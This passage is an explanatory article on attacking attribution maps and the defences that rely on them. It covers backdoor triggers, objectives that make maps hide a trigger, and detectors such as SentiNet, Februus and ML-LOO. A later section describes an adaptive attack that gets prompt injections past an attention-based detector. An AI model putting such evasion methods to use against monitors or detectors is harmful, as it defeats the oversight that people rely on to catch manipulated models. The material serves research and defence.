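# Attacks on attribution maps through model parameters and through inputs, and what they mean for defences that rely on explanations

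## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean to attack one?

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, that show how much each feature contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. In an image, the features are usually pixels, and software displays the scores as colours over the picture, so the map is also called a heatmap or saliency map. In a text, the features are words, and in a loan application they are the entries on the form. An explanation method is the algorithm that computes the map from a model and an input. Researchers developed these methods because a deep neural network computes its output from an enormous number of learned values, and even the people who built it cannot tell from those values why it made a prediction.

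Developers use attribution maps to find faults in models. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes an image classifier that had learned to detect horses by a horse photographer's watermark. A map reveals this shortcut because the high scores lie on the watermark rather than the animal. Security researchers use the same effect to detect attacks. If an attacker has planted a pattern that controls the prediction, the pattern tends to receive high scores, so detectors such as SentiNet search the map for it. An explanation-based defence is any detector, filter, human review or audit whose verdict depends on attribution maps. An attacker who knows of such a defence has a reason to falsify the map.

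### The map depends on the input and on the parameters

Let x stand for the input and θ for the model's parameters, the values that training has set. Let f(x; θ) be the score that the model computes for one class, say "dog"; the model predicts the class with the highest score. The attribution map is then

h(x; θ)

where h is the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution method in the same way, as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one score per feature.

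An attacker can change the input x or the parameters θ. Input manipulation replaces x with an altered input x′ at the time of use, so the defender computes h(x′; θ). Parameter manipulation replaces θ with θ′, either by editing the weights or by poisoning the training data, so the defender computes h(x; θ′). An attacker with access to both can make the defender compute h(x′; θ′).

In the model f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, if each feature's score is the slope of f in that feature, the attribution map is (θ₁, θ₂) for every input. An attacker who can edit the parameters can therefore change the map at will, but changing the input has no effect on it. In a deep network, the slope varies from one input to the next, often abruptly, so an attacker can also change the map by changing the input.

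An attacker can also control h. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 systematization of attacks on explanations, describes a system operator who runs a biased model but reports explanations computed from an unbiased stand-in. Defenders who hold the model and run the explanation method themselves face only changes to x and θ.

### How explanation methods compute the scores

The simplest method is the plain gradient:

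hᵢ(x; θ) = |∂f(x; θ)/∂xᵢ|

The score of feature i is the rate at which the class score changes with a tiny change in feature i. A colour image has three values per pixel, and so three gradients. Noppel notes that the usual procedure keeps the largest of the three and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. Some versions keep the gradient's sign, so that a negative score marks a feature that counts against the class.

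A gradient measures the output's sensitivity to a feature at one point, which is not quite the same as the feature's contribution. Sarpong and Commey give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, and the feature is responsible for all of that rise. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only about 0.034. A gradient map therefore shows the feature as nearly irrelevant, even without an attack.

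Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value:

hᵢ(x; θ) = xᵢ · ∂f(x; θ)/∂xᵢ

For the two-feature model above, this yields θ₁x₁ and θ₂x₂, which add up to the output. For non-linear models, the scores do not generally add up to the output. In the flattened curve, the score is still 0.034 because x equals 1.

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, Aₖ, that shows where in the image the filter was active. Grad-CAM first computes a weight αₖ for each grid, the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid. It then adds up the weighted grids:

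h(x; θ) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The last step enlarges the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM maps are smoother and blurrier than gradient maps, and people find them easier to read. They also depend on the class being explained. Noppel uses a photograph of a dog and a cat, in which the map for "labrador" highlights the dog and the map for "tabby cat" highlights the cat.

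LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs, whereas the three methods above need access to its internals. LIME cuts an image into patches of neighbouring pixels and makes many copies of the image, each with a different selection of patches greyed out. It queries the model on every copy (about 2,000 times by default, according to Noppel) and records the probability of the original class. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The map shows each patch's coefficient in this formula.

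SHAP estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the features enter the input one at a time in random order, with a reference value standing in for each feature that has not yet entered. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature enters. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The common variant KernelSHAP therefore queries the model on only a sample of subsets. It then fits a linear formula much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on altered inputs that are unlike its training data, and attackers can exploit this difference.

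Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. So there is no agreed true map to judge the others against. Attacking a map therefore means making it differ from the one that the same method, with the same settings, would have produced for the untouched input and an honestly trained model.

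### Adversarial examples, backdoors and what the attacker knows

Attacks on attribution maps grew out of attacks on predictions and share their vocabulary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model errs, without changing the model itself. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, mention work in which changing a single pixel was enough to cause a misclassification.

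A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. The attacker usually adds the trigger to some of the training images and labels those images with the desired class, so that the model learns to associate the two. This can happen when a company pays someone else to train its model. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, and the backdoor may never be activated. Noppel compares the backdoor to the horse classifier's watermark, since in both cases the prediction rests on something with no causal relation to the task. Unlike the watermark, which appears with some regularity in the data, a trigger appears when the attacker decides.

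How much damage an attacker can do depends partly on access. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients to find the most effective change. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs and has to work by trial and error or develop the attack on a substitute model. The terms also describe explanation methods: Grad-CAM is a white-box method and LIME a black-box one. The two uses are independent, so an attacker who trained the model, and therefore has white-box access, may well be trying to fool an auditor who uses LIME.

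The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is one designed with the defence in mind. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a small, compact region of the map has very high scores. An ordinary attacker looks only for a change that produces the wrong prediction, while an adaptive attacker also requires that the change leave no such region in the map. According to Noppel, this added requirement can often be met because every explanation method uses a heuristic to reduce a network's complicated behaviour to a small set of scores, and an attacker who knows the heuristic can target it.

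### Three goals

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to change the prediction but keep the map, change the map but keep the prediction, or change both. The cases in the table come from Baniecki and Biecek's survey.

| Goal | Prediction | Map | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving attack | stays the same | changes | An invisible perturbation leaves a photo's label at "dog" but gives the photo a drastically different map |
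| Explanation-preserving attack | changes | stays the same | A trigger switches the predicted class of a backdoored model, while the map still looks like the original one |
| Dual attack | changes | changes | A trigger switches the predicted class and also brings up a false map that covers the switch |

An attacker can pursue the same goal by either route. The dog photograph is an example of input manipulation, but Baniecki and Biecek also show a prediction-preserving attack through the parameters, in which the model labels a picture "otter" with or without a certain sticker on it, and the sticker changes only the Grad-CAM map.

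In practice the attacker writes the goal as a quantity to minimise. For an explanation-preserving attack it has the form

(penalty while the prediction is not the wanted one) + d(h(x′; θ′), h(x; θ))

where d measures the distance between two maps. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the input, the parameters or both until the sum is small. For a prediction-preserving attack the first term penalises a wrong prediction, and the second rewards a changed map.

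An attacker who wants the map to stay the same is safer aiming for the map that an honest model would have given, including its flaws. Noppel argues that a map like one a human expert would draw, with all the high scores on the dog, could expose the attack, because honestly trained models do not necessarily produce maps that match human annotations.

### Targeted and untargeted changes to the map

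An attacker who wants to change the map can be more or less particular about the result. In a targeted attack there is a target map r, the map that the attacker wants the defender to see, and the attacker minimises

d(h(x′; θ′), r)

The target might be a plain square in a harmless corner of the image, the same for every input. In an untargeted attack any map will do so long as it differs from the original, and the attacker maximises

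d(h(x′; θ′), h(x; θ))

A common variant lowers the ranking of the k features that scored highest in the original map, regardless of which features replace them.

Noppel and Wressnegger call a third kind of attack semi-targeted. The desired map differs from input to input, but a fixed rule derives it from the original. The rule may invert the map, so that high scores become low and low scores high, or it may erase the scores at one spot, where a manipulated patch sits, and keep the rest intact. Erasing one spot is the obvious choice for someone who has to hide a trigger, since everything else in the map remains as the defender expects it.

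An attacker cannot produce every target map. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that a map with zero relevance everywhere, for example, may be impossible. They suggest that researchers measuring a targeted attack use the genuine map of another ordinary input as the target, which at least guarantees a plausible target. Attacks on predictions can also be targeted or untargeted. An attacker may need malware to be classified as "harmless", or may accept any wrong label.

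### What limits the attacker

Without limits every attack would succeed trivially. Anyone can change a map by swapping the dog photograph for a picture of a bus. Researchers therefore require that an altered input look unchanged, which they usually express as

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

for some small number ε, with d now measuring the distance between inputs. The choice of distance decides what "small" means. Under the maximum norm, written L∞, no pixel may move by more than ε. With brightness values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere between 92 and 108, and the attacker may shift every pixel in the image by that much. The L₂ norm limits the overall size of the change, so one pixel can move further if others move less. These are crude stand-ins for human eyesight, and Noppel mentions measures such as the structural similarity index, or SSIM, that aim to come closer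 to it for images.

Some situations call for other limits on what the attacker can change. An attacker who sticks a printed label on a road sign can change the pixels the label covers as much as the printer allows, but cannot change the rest. This limits the attacker to one region, where the change may be perfectly visible. Some attackers cannot compute a new change for each input, so they must find a single change that works on every input, such as a fixed trigger.

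A manipulated model has to survive the tests that its buyer or operator runs before deployment. Noppel and Wressnegger give two versions of this condition. The weaker one concerns accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

accuracy(θ) − accuracy(θ′) ≤ ε

Under the accuracy condition, the manipulated model may be only slightly less accurate than an honestly trained one, but it may make different mistakes. The stricter agreement condition requires the two models to predict the same class on all but a fraction ε of inputs, including those they get wrong. Two models that are each 95 per cent accurate can disagree on 10 per cent of inputs if their errors never coincide. Noppel considers accuracy the more sensible condition in most scenarios, and agreement the right one when an attacker replaces a model already in use, whose operators might notice familiar inputs receiving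 different labels. A backdoored model can pass either test because the tester's ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger.

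## Which defences rely on attribution maps, and what do they assume?

An accuracy test does not reveal a backdoor, so defenders have looked for signs of the attack in the attribution map, where the trigger tends to receive high scores. Most of these defences check each input while the model is in use, but others clean training data or guide human analysts.

### SentiNet: paste the suspicious region onto other images

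SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is a detector for attacks that occupy a small, contiguous part of an image and work on any image. Examples are backdoor triggers and adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an unmodified model predict, say, "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. Such an attack should also change the model's predictions on the defender's own images, and SentiNet tests for this in four steps.

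1. It collects other classes that the picture might contain. It splits the image into segments, runs the model on each one and keeps the two most confident predictions that differ from the prediction for the whole image.
2. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps the pixels that score at least 15 per cent of the maximum. This region may cover a genuine object as well as the trigger, for example a face and a pattern in the corner. SentiNet therefore computes maps for the other classes too and subtracts their regions.
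3. It pastes the remaining region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the suspicious class. A large region can cause errors simply by covering the object underneath. As a control, SentiNet pastes a patch of the same shape filled with random noise and records the model's average confidence.
4. Each input now has two numbers, the count of fooled images and the average confidence under noise. SentiNet fits a curve around the values that clean inputs produce, and treats an input that lies too far outside the curve as an attack.

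The last step needs no examples of attacks, so the defender does not have to guess what the trigger looks like.

In the original tests, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 triggered images that had fooled a backdoored face-recognition network, and 333 of the 338 adversarial patches that had fooled an unmodified image classifier. It did worse on a road-sign network whose trigger was a yellow flower, where it caught 114 of 134 attacks and raised a false alarm on 19 of 145 clean signs, probably because that network's Grad-CAM maps were coarser. Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana with a printed patch beside it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7 per cent of the frames that contained it and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the frames that did not. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which is too long for a self-driving car.

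Chou and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker. Grad-CAM is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how each pixel affects the map. They added noise to a whole image and produced a map visually identical to one caused by a patch. They set this attack aside because their threat model lets the attacker change only a small region, and noise in the top-left corner could not move the highlighted area to the bottom right. They then optimised patches both to fool the classifier and to stay out of the Grad-CAM region. At the best balance between the two aims, only about 10 per cent of attempts achieved both. The defence also failed to detect semi-transparent patches that covered more than 35 per cent of the image, and these still succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

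All the tested attacks on Grad-CAM changed the input. None involved training the model to produce a false map, although an attacker had supposedly built or modified two of the three networks in the main tests.

### Februus: remove the region and repaint it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also uses Grad-CAM, but it repairs the input instead of rejecting it, because some systems have to act on what they see. A car approaching a stop sign, for example, must respond to it even if someone has stuck a trigger on the sign. Februus rescales the Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and replaces the region above a threshold with a grey box. An image-generating network then fills in the missing part before the picture goes to the classifier, because grey boxes alone can reduce the classifier's accuracy by as much as 10 per cent. The generating network learns from unlabelled images with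 boxes placed at random, so it needs no examples of triggers.

A low threshold removes more of the image, so the removed area is more likely to include the whole trigger, but there is also more to repaint. Doan and colleagues removed as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2 per cent.

They tested Februus on small photographs, two sets of traffic signs and a set of faces. In all four cases, the trigger worked on 100 per cent of inputs before the repair and on at most 0.25 per cent afterwards. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two percentage points, and the whole process took 6 to 30 milliseconds. Noppel later tested Februus against an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and got a weaker result. Attack success fell from 100 to 6.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 92.5 to 85.6 per cent.

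Doan and colleagues tested their defence against more kinds of adaptive attack than most designers of such defences do. A backdoor that responds only to certain people's faces still worked 15 per cent of the time after the repair. A trigger covering a quarter of the image rarely succeeded, but accuracy fell to about 81 per cent because so much of the picture needed repainting. Adding strong noise to the input misled Grad-CAM, but it also stopped the trigger from working.

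Their most relevant test changed the parameters. They trained a backdoored model to minimise

classification loss + γ · ‖Grad-CAM map‖²

where the second term applies only to images with the trigger, and γ sets how strongly training penalises high scores in their maps. With a small γ, Grad-CAM still highlighted the trigger and Februus removed it. With a large γ, the backdoor worked less often, accuracy fell and the model's average confidence dropped below 20 per cent, which could itself alert a defender. Doan and colleagues concluded that hiding the trigger comes at a high price.

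That conclusion was too general. The penalty pushes the entire map towards zero, although hiding the trigger requires low scores only where the trigger is. Doan and colleagues also tried to force the map away from the trigger or to make it random, with similar results. But an attacker can aim for the map the same image would have without the trigger, and Noppel later evaded both SentiNet and Februus this way.

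### Detectors that classify the map itself

SentiNet and Februus need a compact region to cut out. An ordinary adversarial example may have no such region, because its perturbation can cover the whole image. Detectors for such inputs instead classify the full set of attribution scores as normal or suspicious. An early example, Attacks Meet Interpretability, looked for neurons tied to facial attributes and therefore worked only for face recognition.

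Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, applied SHAP to the neurons of the network's second-to-last layer instead of to the pixels. These neurons respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. For each neuron and each class, SHAP estimates how much the neuron pushes the prediction towards that class. A layer of 64 neurons and ten classes therefore gives 640 numbers, which they call the input's signature. They trained a second neural network to distinguish the signatures of normal inputs from those of adversarial inputs.

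They expected a difference because a small perturbation can change some of the features a network relies on but not others. In one example, they altered a picture of a car until the model predicted "cat". The altered picture's signature kept two of the five bands typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. A normal image of a car or a cat would not show this mixture.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The results were about the same when Fidel and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on that type.

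Those attacks all targeted only the prediction. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and said they would not be easy because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. An attacker therefore cannot use the most direct method, differentiating through that computation, but black-box attacks remain possible.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler score. Leave-one-out erases one pixel at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class c falls:

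hᵢ(x; θ) = f_c(x; θ) − f_c(x₍ᵢ₎; θ)

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with feature i set to zero. In most normal images, erasing a single pixel changes very little, so the scores lie close together. Yang and colleagues found that the scores spread out more in adversarial images, probably because the perturbation moves the image to an unstable region near the boundary between two classes. They measured the spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, if the middle half of the scores lies between −0.001 and 0.001 for a normal image and between −0.02 and 0.02 for an adversarial one, the ranges are 0.002 and 0.04, and a threshold can separate the two images.

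An attacker can defeat this basic version without considering the map, by pushing the image so far past the decision boundary that the model is highly confident in the wrong class. Erasing one pixel then changes the output little, as in a normal image. Yang and colleagues therefore developed a multi-layer version, ML-LOO. It also computes leave-one-out scores for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remain, and combines the spreads of the scores using logistic regression.

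On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, ML-LOO had an AUC of at least 0.98 against all six attacks in the main comparison. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the settings a defender would use. On CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against one strong attack on one network, but when Yang and colleagues limited false alarms to 1 per cent of normal images, it detected only 7 per cent of adversarial ones. At 5 per cent false alarms, it detected 66 per cent.

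The six attacks again targeted only the prediction. Yang and colleagues did criticise an earlier detector that fed saliency maps to a second neural network, because a white-box attacker could perturb the image to fool both networks at once. The same objection applies to the SHAP signatures. It also applies in part to ML-LOO, since a leave-one-out score is the difference between two model outputs, and an attacker can compute gradients through it.

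### Cleaning the training data

A defender who trains the model can use attribution maps to look for poisoned images in the data. Suppose an attacker has put a coloured sticker on some "speed limit 50" signs and labelled them "speed limit 80". A network trained on these data will recognise most signs in the "80" class by the digits and the poisoned ones by the sticker, so the two groups will have different attribution maps.

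Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the class score backwards from the output, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. They kept the pixels that made up 99 per cent of the total and used a clustering algorithm to divide the class into two groups. Their distance measure compares the shapes the scores form and ignores position, so two maps that each highlight a small square count as similar even if the squares are in different places.

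Schulth and colleagues compared the method with activation clustering, which groups images by the activity of a hidden layer instead of by their attribution maps. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reported nearly 100 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits when 10 per cent of the data were poisoned. The table gives the share of poisoned traffic signs that each method found in the comparison.

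| Poisoned share of the class | Found by activation clustering | Found by heatmap clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 90.8% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

At a 10 per cent poisoning rate, activation clustering found slightly more poisoned images than heatmap clustering, but it also discarded about 14 per cent of the clean images, while heatmap clustering discarded none. At 2 per cent, both methods missed every poisoned image and discarded almost half of the clean ones. This is probably because the algorithm always makes two groups and, with so few poisoned images, divides the clean ones instead. The backdoor still worked every time at 2 per cent, so an attacker could escape this defence by poisoning fewer images.

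Schulth and colleagues also tested attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal them. Heatmap clustering detected at least 96 per cent of the poisoned images when they made up 5 per cent or more of the class. With a fainter sticker, it detected 74 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for activation clustering. In all these tests, the defender already knew which class to suspect, and no attacker tried to make the maps of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones.

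### An analyst who reads the top ten features

In some defences, a person makes the final decision. Noppel describes a malware detector for Android apps that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. The detector has a precision of about 66 per cent, so roughly one in three apps it flags is harmless, and an analyst has to check the alarms. The explanation method ranks the features by their contribution to the detector's decision, and the analyst reads the top ten, a number Noppel chose because it is easy to examine by hand.

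For one malicious app, the list of the ten highest-scoring features included permissions to draw windows over other apps and to read the phone's state, and a call that obtains the phone's location from the mobile network. An analyst would find these suspicious. The short list saves the analyst time, but it also means an attacker needs to control only the ten highest scores.

Noppel measures how many features two such lists share, which does not show how an analyst would judge the app. Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, reviewed the use of explanations in security and found that researchers had evaluated them with user studies in only 14 per cent of cases. Researchers have largely not measured how often an analyst would catch an attack from an unmanipulated map, let alone a manipulated one.

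### Recent detectors for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to text. Many of the new detectors use attention weights. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), these weights set how much it draws on each of the other tokens. Detectors can use the weights much like attribution scores, although the weights don't directly measure a token's contribution to the output.

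Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, look for trigger words in the input of text classifiers. They give each token t the score

s(t) = (A(t) − Ā) · G(t)/Ḡ

where A(t) is the total attention that the token receives, G(t) is the size of the gradient of the predicted class score at that token, and Ā and Ḡ are the averages over the sentence. A token scores highly if it stands out on both measures. If the highest score in a sentence exceeds a threshold set on clean sentences, the defence changes one or two characters of the suspect token, turning the trigger "cf" into "cxf", say, and runs the model again. Das and colleagues report lower attack success than earlier defences achieved on three classifiers of the BERT family. But they assume that the triggers are short, rare words, and the three attacks in their tests all predate the defence.

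Other detectors look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document so that a language model follows it instead of the user's request. Attention Tracker (Hung and colleagues, 2025) relies on what *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes as a drift of attention from the user's task towards the injected text. In the version that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests, 30 normal sentences and 30 artificial injections are enough to select the parts of the attention mechanism that react most strongly. The detector averages the attention these parts give to the trusted instruction and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

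*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports an adaptive attack on Attention Tracker. The attacker optimises a short string of text in front of the injected instruction, using an objective with one term for escaping detection and another for making the model obey. The attack raised the share of injections that the detector missed from 0 to 66 per cent on one benchmark and from 69 to 100 per cent on another. Before the attack, the detector had an AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks, which means it ranked injections above clean inputs perfectly. It still missed 69 per cent of injections on the second benchmark because its threshold was in the wrong place.

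Newer detectors replace the single threshold with a trained model. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on attention from many layers, on the grounds that averaging a few values discards most of the information. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also trains a detector on attention, because an informed attacker can make the injected text look innocent. These designs make better use of the signal, but the attacker's text still influences the attention weights they take as input.

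### Three assumptions

The defences differ in what they compute, but they all depend on the same three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack leaves a trace | An attack on the prediction also changes the map in a way that the defence can recognise | Input manipulation |
| The computation is correct | The stated explanation method runs on the actual input and the model in use | An operator who reports maps from a different model |
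| The model is honest | Nobody has chosen the parameters in order to shape the map | Parameter manipulation |

SentiNet and Februus were built for models that an attacker may have backdoored, so neither requires trustworthy predictions. Both nevertheless rely on Grad-CAM maps computed from the suspect model. They assume that the attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger but did not manipulate how that response appears in the map.

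An attacker who manipulates the input leaves the model unchanged, and the map is still computed correctly, but it lacks the trace that the defence expects. Chou and colleagues showed that noise over a whole image could forge a Grad-CAM map on an unmodified network. SentiNet avoids this problem only by assuming that the attacker cannot change the whole image. SHAP signatures and ML-LOO cannot rely on that assumption, because they are meant to catch attackers who can do so.

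Manipulating a model's parameters makes its attribution maps misleading, which removes the trace that the defence relies on. Recomputing the map does not help the defender, because a correct computation on the manipulated model gives the same misleading result every time. The manipulation can also affect every input that contains the trigger, so the attacker does not have to prepare a separate perturbation for each one.

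Heatmap clustering is a less clear case because the defender trains the model, so an attacker can influence its parameters only through the poisoned data. Noppel and Wressnegger wrote in 2024 that it was an open question how an attacker could falsify maps by changing only training inputs or labels. One possibility they mention is to surround a chosen image with poisoned examples that alter its map, but this is demanding even for a few images.

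## How can a small change to the input change the map?

An attacker who leaves the model alone has to find a second input that looks like the original but has a different attribution map. Such inputs exist because a model's output can stay almost level while its slope changes. Take a model with two features:

f = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(100 · x₂)

Its gradient is (1, cos(100 · x₂)), so both features score 1 at x₂ = 0. If the attacker raises x₂ to about 0.016, the second score falls to 0, but the output rises by only 0.01. The attacker can cancel that rise by lowering x₁ by 0.01. The output is then the same as before, but the map shows x₂ as irrelevant.

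The sine term adds a small ripple to the output. It changes the output by at most 0.01, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 when the input moves by about 0.03. Attacks on deep networks exploit similar ripples, though the attacker has to search for them.

### Searching for an input with a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set up this search as an optimisation. They begin with an image x and a target map r, which they usually take from a different image. They then look for an altered image x′ that minimises

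‖h(x′; θ) − r‖² + γ · ‖F(x′; θ) − F(x; θ)‖²

where F is the list of the model's outputs for all classes. The map term shrinks as the map approaches the target. The output term penalises any change in the outputs, and γ sets how much that penalty counts. Because F covers every class, a successful attack preserves the model's confidence and its scores for the other classes as well as the predicted label.

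At each step, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the sum, changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and cuts any impossible brightness values back to the valid range. Most of the attacks took 1,500 steps. The formula does not limit the size of the perturbation, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how closely the altered image resembled the original. An attacker who wants a firm limit can also cut any change to a pixel larger than ε back to ε.

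The search is difficult on the most common kind of network, whose neurons use ReLU to set negative values to zero. ReLU's slope is therefore 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the prediction of such a network is piecewise linear and its gradient map is piecewise constant, so the map stays the same within each region of inputs and changes suddenly at the boundary. To lower the map term, the attacker needs to know how the map changes with each pixel. A gradient map is already a derivative, so this requires a second derivative, which is zero within each region. The search therefore has no direction to follow, even if a very different map lies just across the boundary.

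Dombrowski and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with a smooth function during the search:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus rounds off ReLU's corner, so the second derivative is no longer zero. With β = 10, its slope rises from 0.27 at z = −0.1 to 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.73 at z = 0.1. A larger β makes the corner sharper and the match to ReLU closer. Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during most attacks, which helped slightly. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. The attacker smooths only a private copy of the model and leaves the defender's copy unchanged.

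### Why the slope can turn while the output stays level

All the inputs that produce a given output form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes wherever the surface bends. In the two-feature model, the surface through the origin is the wavy line x₁ = −0.01 · sin(100 · x₂). An attacker who moves the input along this line changes the map without changing the output.

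Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this change for networks that use softplus:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d_g(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d_g(p, p₀)

p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, and h is the gradient scaled to length 1. The distance d_g is the length of the shortest path between the inputs that stays on the surface. λ_max is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The map can change by at most the sharpest curvature times the distance along the surface. The proof requires that the gradient never shrinks to zero in that neighbourhood.

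In the two-feature model, the attacker's path is about 0.019 long and the sharpest curvature is 100, so the map can change by at most 1.9. The scaled gradient moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (1, 0), a distance of 0.77.

The limit grows with β, so smoothing the network by lowering β can also serve as a defence. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinitely large β, for which the theorem sets no limit. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not show that every highly curved network is easy to attack. It also covers only the gradient method, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing made other methods harder to manipulate too.

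Besides curvature, the number of pixels helps explain why such small changes are enough, as *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) argues. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose the weights are all the same size and their squares add up to 1. The total then rises by 10ε with 100 inputs, and by 388ε with the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image. The larger rise may take the neuron to a point where its slope is quite different.

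In a model with one neuron, this would multiply all the scores by the same factor and leave their proportions unchanged. In a larger network, the slopes of different neurons change by different amounts, so the proportions change too. Ghorbani and colleagues found that their attacks worked less well on CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values, than on larger photographs. This fits the argument, although they used a different network for each set of images.

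### Changing the map but keeping the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues tested mainly untargeted attacks. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 classes, and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. They ran each attack for 300 steps and, among the images that still received the original label, kept the one whose map had changed most.

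The attacks targeted three explanation methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT also uses a reference image, but it traces differences in the neurons' activity back through the network. All three methods gave very different maps for the altered images than for the originals, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

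When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise by moving every pixel up or down by 8 levels, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the map hardly changed. The top 1,000 make up only about 2 per cent of the image, and small local changes can reorder them. A low overlap between the top pixels before and after is therefore weak evidence that a person would notice a difference. The movement of the map's centre of mass agreed better with visible changes, and the attack that maximised this movement changed the maps most visibly.

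Ghorbani and colleagues also tried to shift the map's focus to a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus to a cloud above the truck without changing the label. They give no average result for this attack because each image needs its own target region.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and altered images so that their maps matched an entire target map. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, for each of six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat in another picture. In another, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

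All the photographs kept their original labels. The median change in the model's outputs, across all classes together, was around 0.001. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and their maps closely resembled the targets. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks.

Neither group attacked Grad-CAM, although Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods these two papers covered. The main evidence on Grad-CAM comes from attacks that also change the prediction.

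### Changing the prediction but keeping a normal map

To get past a detector that looks for unusual maps, an attacker needs an explanation-preserving attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, call their attack ADV². It minimises

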